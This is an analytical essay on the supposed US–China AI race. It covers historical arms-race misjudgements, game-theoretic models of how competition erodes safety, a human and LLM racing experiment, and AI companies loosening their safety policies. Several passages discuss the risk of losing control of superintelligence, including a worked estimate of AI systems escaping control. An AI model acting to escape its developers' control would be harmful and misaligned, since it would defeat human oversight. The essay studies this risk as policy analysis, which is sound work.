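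The sceptics are also less independent of each other than they look. Yi-Ling Liu based her article for Transformer on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. The sceptics are probably right about China's published priorities, but they can be less sure about what its leaders say in private or what they will want in two years.

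### How much a rival's capability matters

The usual reply to the sceptics is that China's intentions matter less than its capabilities. Governments can change their minds in a week, but building an industry takes years, so military planners tend to prepare for what a rival is able to do. AI strengthens this argument in one respect, because the owner of a model that finds faults in factory software for commercial reasons could also use it to find weaknesses in another country's power grid without building anything new.

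Some American warnings about China do not depend on showing that it is racing to build advanced AI today. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would come to see the importance of AGI. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Vice President JD Vance said that if America paused to work on safety, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI controlled by the People's Republic of China).

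China is close enough to the United States in AI for its capability to matter. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure, and DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's o1. R1 was an open model, so outsiders could check how good it was.

The gap is weak evidence of how fast China would advance alone, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use for distillation. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that by speeding up, a leader often speeds up its rivals too.

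If they are right, worry about Chinese capability is a better argument for protecting American models from theft and copying than for rushing to build new ones. It might also justify the chip controls, since McGuire thinks total computing power is what counts. It does not explain why testing a model properly before release would be a mistake, unless the tests took long enough to use up the lead. And if capability is what counts, China has even more reason to fear the United States, which is ahead.

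### Two earlier races against an absent rival

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes two occasions when brilliant, well-meaning Americans believed they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy and later found that the enemy was not racing. He wrote it to warn people who work on AI risk, many of whom he thought might one day support an American rush to build AGI.

German scientists were the first to split a heavy atomic nucleus. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter urging action. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. The resulting Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of US GDP at its peak. Many of its scientists were refugees from Europe who had good reason to fear a German bomb.

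Germany decided against a full-scale atomic bomb programme in June 1942, six months before the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was short of raw materials and labour. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, could not rule out that the reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

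By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project only to deter Hitler, then left it, but very few of his colleagues did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States used the bomb on Japan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, helped greatly by spies inside the American project.

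The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) accepts that the scientists were right to start work on the atomic bomb, given how little they knew in 1942. Their mistake is clearer in the years that followed, when better intelligence could have shown them that they were racing alone. Belfield suggests, though nobody can test it, that without the sprint to build the bomb, nuclear weapons might have come a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death, when international control might have been easier to agree. Einstein later called his own part the greatest mistake of his life.

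The missile gap began in a similar way. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. In November the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960, or 1961 at the latest, and thousands later in the decade. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to strike back.

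Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND around this time, was one of the analysts working on the problem. He and his colleagues believed they were saving the world, and he worked 70-hour weeks. He did not join RAND's generous pension plan, because he did not expect to live long enough to draw on it.

According to Ellsberg's memoir, a secret American estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about 40. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Army and Navy had doubted all along that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but few people had listened to them.

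The estimate also changed Ellsberg's view of what the Soviet Union wanted. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years after their first test, during the only period when a surprise attack might have worked, but they chose not to. The analysts had inferred hostile aims partly from an arsenal that did not exist. This is a problem for the view that only capability matters, because the experts misjudged capability as well as intentions.

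Belfield picked these cases because they make good warnings, so they do not show how often such fears are mistaken. He also gives an example of the opposite error, in which American intelligence expected after the war that the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build a bomb. Other countries have misread the United States too. In the 1970s Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were secretly breaking the new treaty against biological weapons, although President Nixon had shut down the American programme. Because of that assumption, the Soviet Union broke the treaty itself with the largest biological weapons programme in history.

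### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike Nazi Germany, which had no serious atomic bomb programme, China has companies whose AI models are only months behind the best. American researchers can download and test many of these models, so they are unlikely to be wrong about whether China has a serious AI industry. They could still badly misjudge the models that companies keep private, or the Chinese government's intentions.

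A hidden AI programme would also be harder to rule out than a missile force. A satellite can photograph a large data centre as well as a missile site, but the picture does not show what the chips are computing. The Bulletin cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so tempt its rivals to spend heavily on pursuing something that may be impossible. Khrushchev did much the same with a few boasts about missiles.

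Fears of a German bomb and a missile gap led to government projects, and a government that discovered its mistake could have cut the funding. Private companies pay for most American AI. Belfield's hypothetical sprint to AGI would cost the United States about $84 billion a year, the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Anthropic alone owes about $70 billion for computing over the next 12 months. If American officials learned that China had no interest in AGI, Anthropic would still owe that money and compete with OpenAI.

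It is unclear whether a mistaken AI race would do more or less harm than the earlier ones. Unneeded missiles have no use in peacetime, whereas AI can help to cure diseases or run a business even if the rival turns out not to have been racing. But nobody knows whether the United States could control a superintelligence, as it could the missiles it didn't need.

### Is talk of a race harmful?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in November 2017, a few months after China's plan. They argued that the language of a race might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between countries more likely. They accepted that the race was partly real, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and states such as China had announced ambitious goals. But they wanted AI researchers to look for other ways of describing the situation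 that would make cooperation easier.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become blunter. In work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls it a dangerous fiction because it could come true if enough people act on it. Like Transformer, AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* focuses on who benefits, calling the supposed arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms".

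The harm done by race talk is hard to separate from the harm done by policies. Chip controls took away Chinese companies' access to chips, and different wording would not have restored it. Race talk has not made diplomacy impossible either, since the two governments agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026. The Chinese delegate's complaint in Shanghai is some of the best evidence that the words themselves matter, but it is one remark, relayed by an American who dislikes the race framing.

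Other critics object mainly to the word "arms". Heather Roff, a military technology ethicist, argued in 2019 that competition over AI is not an arms race because AI is a broad set of techniques with mostly civilian uses. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicts many AI arms races rather than one, as different countries and armed groups develop algorithms for different purposes. AI does not meet Scharre's spending test for an arms race, and he thinks the term makes countries worry about the wrong thing. He considers falling behind less dangerous than rushing unsafe systems into use for fear of falling behind.

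Calling the competition over AI an arms race affects what people think governments should do. The traditional remedy for an arms race is a treaty that limits the number of weapons on each side. Such a treaty would be hard to write for AI, which is also used in hospitals and banks, though it might work for particular weapons or for the very large data centres that train frontier models.

### The triple risk

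In the October 2026 paper already mentioned, Rendall and colleagues think the United States could provoke the race it believes it is in. The risks they name are that a rival might overtake the United States, that the contest might lead to war, and that people might lose control of superintelligence.

The simplest risk is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. On its own, this is a weak argument against racing, because a country that holds back might be overtaken too. It is a stronger argument against people who assume that the United States would win a race it had started.

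AI could lead to war by shortening the time leaders have to decide in a crisis. A country that was losing ground might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes, so two countries might each expect to win a war against the other. A government might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that last danger. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither nuclear power would lightly attack the other over what looks like computer research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba and might do so again if Chinese AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

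If people who warn about superintelligence convince political leaders that it is real and close, those leaders may become more careful about building it, but also more willing to use force against a rival that is building it.

Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build advanced AI carries a risk of losing control of the AI. A race would leave less time and money for alignment work, make governments more secretive and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

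Aschenbrenner cites the same danger as a reason to race. He says a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and give up some of its advantage to work on alignment, then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, that either China would accept American terms or the United States could overthrow its government without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would care enough about alignment to stop. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

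Aschenbrenner's plan also has a practical difficulty. The seven-month lead belongs to the United States as a whole, but the top model typically keeps its place for only about seven weeks, so the country could use its lead to slow down only if its companies did so together.

Rendall and colleagues hope that the two countries can at least share research on alignment, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike these locks, which do not make a bomb more powerful, some alignment methods also make AI more useful, so a government that believes it is in a race may not want to share them.

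## How a race can lower safety in theory and in experiments

Most insiders who fear the race believe it leaves developers less time and money for safety. This need not be true of every race. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, yet they usually test a medicine for years before selling it. Since 2013 researchers have used mathematical models to work out when competition makes developers careless, and in 2026 two of them reported an experiment in which people competed in a simplified AI race for money.

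These models are useful for finding out which features of a race matter, such as how close the rivals are and what they know about each other. Researchers can't use them to measure how dangerous the real race is, because they choose the input values themselves.

### A leader with a rival close behind

Much of this work starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

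A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, and both know that A is ahead in capability by *d*. A would like to be as safe as possible, but the more precautions it takes, the easier it is for B to overtake. If A chooses safety *s*, B has two options:

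- B can let A win. A succeeds with probability *s*, so B gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
- B can overtake A by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. B then gets about *s* − *d*.

B will overtake if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The most safety A can afford is therefore *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3, it produces these results:

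| Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if A chose a safety of 0.8, B could overtake it with a safety of 0.5 and get 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it would get by letting A win. If A chooses 0.6, B gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or lets A win, so it has no reason to overtake. A wins the race in all three rows, and B affects the risk only by being close enough to threaten to overtake A.

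One unit of capability is the amount a team would gain by going from complete safety to none. Suppose dropping every precaution would save a developer six months (an invented figure). A lead of seven weeks, the median for top models in Epoch AI's index, would then equal about 0.27 units, and with an enmity of 1 the leader would run a 73 per cent risk. If all its precautions took only seven weeks, the same lead would equal 1 unit and the leader could take every precaution without falling behind. Safety methods that take less time can therefore make a close race less dangerous.

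A false belief about the race can do as much harm as a close rival. If A's lead is 0.6 and its enmity is 1, it can choose a safety of 0.6. If A thinks its lead is only 0.3, it will choose 0.3, and the risk will rise needlessly from 40 to 70 per cent. Americans who believed in the missile gap made the same kind of mistake when they thought the Soviet Union was ahead.

The model also bears on the argument that a company should race because its rivals are less responsible. Enmity means minding a rival's success, whereas the people Coxon described at Anthropic feared that a rival would be careless. In the model, a team that is behind can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so it cannot claim that the world would be safer if it won, unless it knows how to get more safety out of the same amount of time. The model leaves out that possibility.

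The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down, since a leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions. But the only thing B can do in the model is take fewer precautions. It cannot steal A's work or attack A's data centres, which are the dangers Rendall and colleagues raise against Aschenbrenner.

### More rivals, and knowing where they stand

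In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk is lower. Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and *µ* is 2.

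| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it less safe. A careful team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. The two best teams are also likely to be closer in capability.

Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

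In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about competition in a different way. Each firm in their model divides its limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed amount of money and computing power is spread over more firms, the industry as a whole spends more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI is, on average, worse for them than not reaching it.

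The reason knowledge can be dangerous is less obvious. In one example, two teams know nothing about their capabilities, with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2 as in the table. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a 1 per cent chance of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by half a point. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut its safety.

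Once both competitors know everyone's capability, they no longer act on averages. Three times out of four, the leader is ahead by less than 1 and has to give up some safety to stay in front. In the remaining cases it is far enough ahead to be completely safe, but it would have been safe without the information too, so the information only reduces safety.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was always lowest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, and with enmity and *µ* both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when each knows both.

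Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Developers now publish test scores for each new model and can try each other's products on the day of release, but they know much less about their rivals' unreleased models.

### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot change it after seeing what the others do. Real developers release one model after another and can speed up or slow down in response to a rival. This difference weakens any argument from the paper that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

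Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety, which might stand for the state of alignment research, improves at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the danger grows or stays the same as the gap between capability and safety widens.

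The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit and will accept a high risk of disaster to get it. Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms go at full speed, and safety improves at half that speed. If both firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by only 10 per cent a year. By the model's formula, each firm would prefer that both race rather than both keep pace with safety, unless racing carried more than about a 10 per cent chance of disaster a year. The public could suffer in a disaster but would not share in the profits, so it would presumably want the firms to slow down at a much lower level of risk.

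Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high, racing cannot last, because each firm would rather hold back than accept the risk. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, as in an assurance game. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even if safety improved almost as fast as AI, two firms that expected each other to race might still race.

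Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a large lead before its rival finds out and responds, so it has more to gain from abandoning restraint. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms need to know about each other's unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because the teams in their model can use information only to decide how many precautions to drop, not to reward a careful rival or punish a careless one.

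Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide to the current commercial contest, since companies compete again with every release. The older model fits better if a single breakthrough will decide the race and rivals will get no second chance.

Theorists also disagree about whether a bigger danger makes developers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it does not if everyone would suffer equally. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe once anyone deploys AGI, and a developer is sure that its rival is about to deploy. The developer faces the same 20 per cent whether it waits or goes first, but going first brings the prize, so it goes first. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change the decision, because the developer would face the same chance of it either way.

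This reasoning depends on the rival going ahead whatever the developer does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger for a while, and its rival may also want to pause once the two are level. Altman told Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. For anyone who believes this, even an enormous danger is no reason to hold back, but it should be one for someone who thinks a rival would also slow down.

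### When regulation helps and when it hurts

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use a different kind of model to study when rules against carelessness help. They simulate 100 developers that race in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Careful developers give up some earnings in each round and move at speed 1. Careless ones keep those earnings and move faster, at 1.5 in the main example, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Others start carefully and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

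In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, so a prize worth 100 to a careful developer counts as 150 for a careless one that wins it in two-thirds of the time a careful one would need. The table shows what a developer earns if it avoids a setback.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
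| **Developer is careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is careless** | 150 | 75 |

Two careful developers get 50 each, while two careless ones get 75 each if they avoid a setback. The careless pair therefore does better on average as long as the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent.

A single developer has a stronger reason to be careless than the two have as a pair. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, its expected payoff from being careful is 25, the average of 50 and 0. Its expected payoff from being careless is 112.5, minus losses from setbacks. Being careful is better for it only if the risk of a setback is above 78 per cent.

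The effect of a rule depends on where the risk lies:

- Below 33 per cent, careless development spreads and also earns developers more. A rule against it reduces what they earn.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, careless development spreads although everyone would earn more by being careful. A rule helps.
- Above 78 per cent, developers are careful without a rule.

If more than two developers take part in each race, a rule helps across a wider range of risk levels. With enough developers, there is no level of risk at which they would all be careful without a rule. In a large group, there is a good chance that at least one developer is careless, and that developer wins.

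In a long race, by contrast, the income from each round matters more than a distant prize, so careful strategies do well. Developers are sometimes more cautious than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues think a regulator should then encourage them to take more risks. They also find that speed matters most in a short race, while the result of a long one depends more on how likely a regulator is to catch careless developers.

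Their advice against regulation needs a large qualification, because they measure the good of society by developers' average earnings. They also try a version in which a setback harms other developers in the race, and the results for short races stay the same, but neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race. If a disaster also did the public harm worth ten times the prize, careful development would become better for developers and the public combined at a risk below 5 per cent, and the case for a rule would begin there instead of at 33 per cent.

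The distinction between short and long races is still useful because insiders disagree about which kind they are in. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to produce a winner within a few years expects a short race, where haste is most tempting. The perpetual competition that Askell and colleagues described in 2019 is more like a long one. Two people who agree about how risky AI is could therefore disagree about regulation because they expect races of different lengths.

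### Testing the idea on people

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who had led the work on the regulation model, published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

The participants played in pairs, as rival companies in a technological race. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. They chose at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

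The game lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards there was a 20 per cent chance that it would end. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only winners could suffer a setback, in which case they lost everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

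The table shows what two players could expect to earn by sticking to one choice, alongside how often people actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

People were about equally careful whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent (the difference had a standardised effect size of −0.03). Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that people would be more careful at 90 per cent. The researchers also measured attitudes to risk by asking each participant to pick one of six bets before the game. The choice of bet did not predict how people played, although they had expected attitudes to risk to affect how often people chose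 Unsafe.

The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which did choose Unsafe more often than the other two groups (effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32). But 69 per cent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. Once they allowed for nationality and other differences between participants, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

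Players chose Unsafe more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, and some of those choices may have been sensible despite the risk. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round wins by half a step, and in a nine-round game it carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. A player who makes sure of finishing second can also choose Unsafe at no risk.

### Did falling behind make people careless?

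The clearest pattern in the data was that players tended to do what their opponent had just done, whether that was Safe or Unsafe. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 per cent. Other analyses found a weaker link. In the most detailed one, the odds were 1.8 times as high for players who had just chosen Safe themselves. In the one that the researchers had planned in advance to test the effect of attitudes to risk, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

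The finding in the title is much weaker. In the most detailed analysis, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out how each player had begun the game (p = 0.11). In their simpler analyses, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was not significant either.

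The researchers had not planned to look for either pattern and did so only after their original predictions had failed. They acknowledge this and say that neither pattern proves cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the game so far. Analysing one set of data in enough ways will usually produce a p-value just under 0.05. The copying result is more believable because the effect is larger in most of the analyses and because people behave similarly in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

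The biggest gap in the experiment is that everyone had a rival. To find out whether competition makes people less careful, the researchers would have needed a group that developed the technology alone. Without that group, they can't rule out that people chose Unsafe simply because it paid more in every round, whatever the other player did.

Real companies also differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less careful. A company has staff who may object to a dangerous plan, customers who may leave and lawyers who worry about being sued, and it has billions of dollars at stake instead of a few pounds. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner who caused it, so players could stay safe by staying behind, but if an AI developer lost control of a superintelligence, coming second would protect nobody. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the danger that frightens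 people such as Hubinger.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Han and Fernández Domingos, repeated the game with AI models as the players. They tested seven models in races with two to five players. The models played in different ways, and adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often they chose Unsafe. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated what they stood to earn. They also sometimes changed their choices when the researchers described the same game in different words. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against treating such simulations as evidence of strategy or concern for safety.

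### When rivals can afford to be careful

Nearly all these models assume that safety takes time or money that a developer could have spent on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the resulting neglect of safety as a familiar mechanism. But models that share an assumption tend to produce similar results, so the similarity does not show that the assumption is true. If a precaution also improves a product, a company has reason to take it even in a close race. For example, making a coding agent more reliable could sell more subscriptions.

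Even when safety takes time or money, a race may not make developers careless. In 2019, Askell and colleagues listed five conditions for mutual caution, which help show when developers will stay careful. The assurance game from the start of this account can illustrate these conditions. In that game, each developer gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both are fast. If only one is careful, it gets 1 and the fast one gets 2.5.

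Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from being careful and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from being fast. Being careful is better if *p* is more than two-thirds. Any one of the changes below would lower that threshold to one-half.

| Condition | Change in the game | What might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both careful: 3 rises to 3.5 | Customers pay more for safe products |
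| Low exposure | Careful alone: 1 rises to 1.5 | The developer minds less if its rival wins |
| Low advantage | Fast alone: 2.5 falls to 2 | Courts make careless developers pay for accidents |
| Shared downside | Both fast: 2 falls to 1.5 | A regulator fines every developer that cuts corners |

The remaining condition, high trust, raises *p* itself. Askell and colleagues point out that trust tends to reinforce itself, because a company that is shown trust by another has more reason to trust it in return. Distrust spreads in the same way. The behaviour of participants who copied each other's last move largely fit this pattern.

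The conditions also explain some of the earlier results. When Armstrong and colleagues increase enmity, being careful and losing becomes worse, which raises exposure. When they put the two leading teams close together, cutting corners becomes more advantageous because a small cut in safety is enough to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back when the danger is high because racing together is then bad for both, which is a shared downside.

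Askell and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why drug companies and other established industries do not usually race to the bottom. Regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive to sell. In the table, this reduces the advantage of being fast alone and makes the outcome worse when everyone is fast. The companies still compete hard on price and quality, so they can be careful without giving up competition.

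These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and sometimes the developer cannot either. Many of the people an accident might harm would not be customers. Liability also stops working as a deterrent when the damage is more than a company could pay, since it goes bankrupt whether it owes a trillion dollars or a hundred trillion. Zuckerberg's argument that liability gives each company enough reason to be careful is therefore reasonable for ordinary accidents but much weaker for catastrophes.

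Companies can also set rules for themselves, but this has had mixed results in other industries. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects their plants, and it has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful penalties. A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise may lose only its rivals' trust.

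The value of that trust depends on how long the companies expect to keep competing. If they expect to compete many times, each has a reason to behave well now so that the others will do the same later. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. A developer that expects one company to pull permanently ahead within a year or two has little reason to protect its reputation for keeping promises, because it may never need it again.

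## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written safety policies each allow the company to take fewer precautions when rivals are close or careless. People who believe competition makes AI companies less safe can cite those policies, as well as reports of rushed testing. But both companies also paused some of their most advanced training in 2026, and each held back a model it could have sold. Almost everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies or from anonymous employees.

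### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish new tests for catastrophic risks in one week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. One person complained that the leaders had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams.

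In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, while those who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automation had made its checks faster and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

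OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a fuller version of this answer a few days later. The company said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence", alongside slower studies by experts. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests help much less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, which seems to be what the GPT-4 tester had in mind.

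Competition was probably one reason for the shorter tests. The Financial Times's sources blamed it, and the date of the GPT-4o launch is hard to explain without competition from Google. The faster pace of releases doesn't rule out competition as a cause, because competition is one of the reasons companies release models so often. But neither newspaper showed that a longer test would have found a danger the shorter one missed, so their reports are better evidence of hurried work than of unsafe products.

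### What the policies allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company needs before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version added that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

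This reasoning works best for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help them. It works badly for loss of control, where a rival's carelessness doesn't justify adding to the risk. If two companies each build a system with an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control with disastrous results, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only one company builds such a system.

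The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far a company can lower its safeguards. Two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because neither could go below the other's level. A single careless developer could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, but it does not show that the company has lowered any. Anthropic had already put a similar exception in a footnote to its own policy in October 2024.

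Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not yet meet the safety standards for them. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic now promises to hold back dangerous AI only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", a phrase that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes from Axios. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

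Competition was fairly clearly the cause in this case, because the company said so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The wording also follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Leads on Epoch AI's index are usually so short that Anthropic may seldom have one it considers significant.

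A rival or a regulator could once have held Anthropic to a fairly definite rule, but Anthropic now judges what counts as a "significant lead". A defender of the change could say that the old promise was never believable, since a company that stopped alone would let someone less careful take the lead, and that an honest policy is better than one the company would break.

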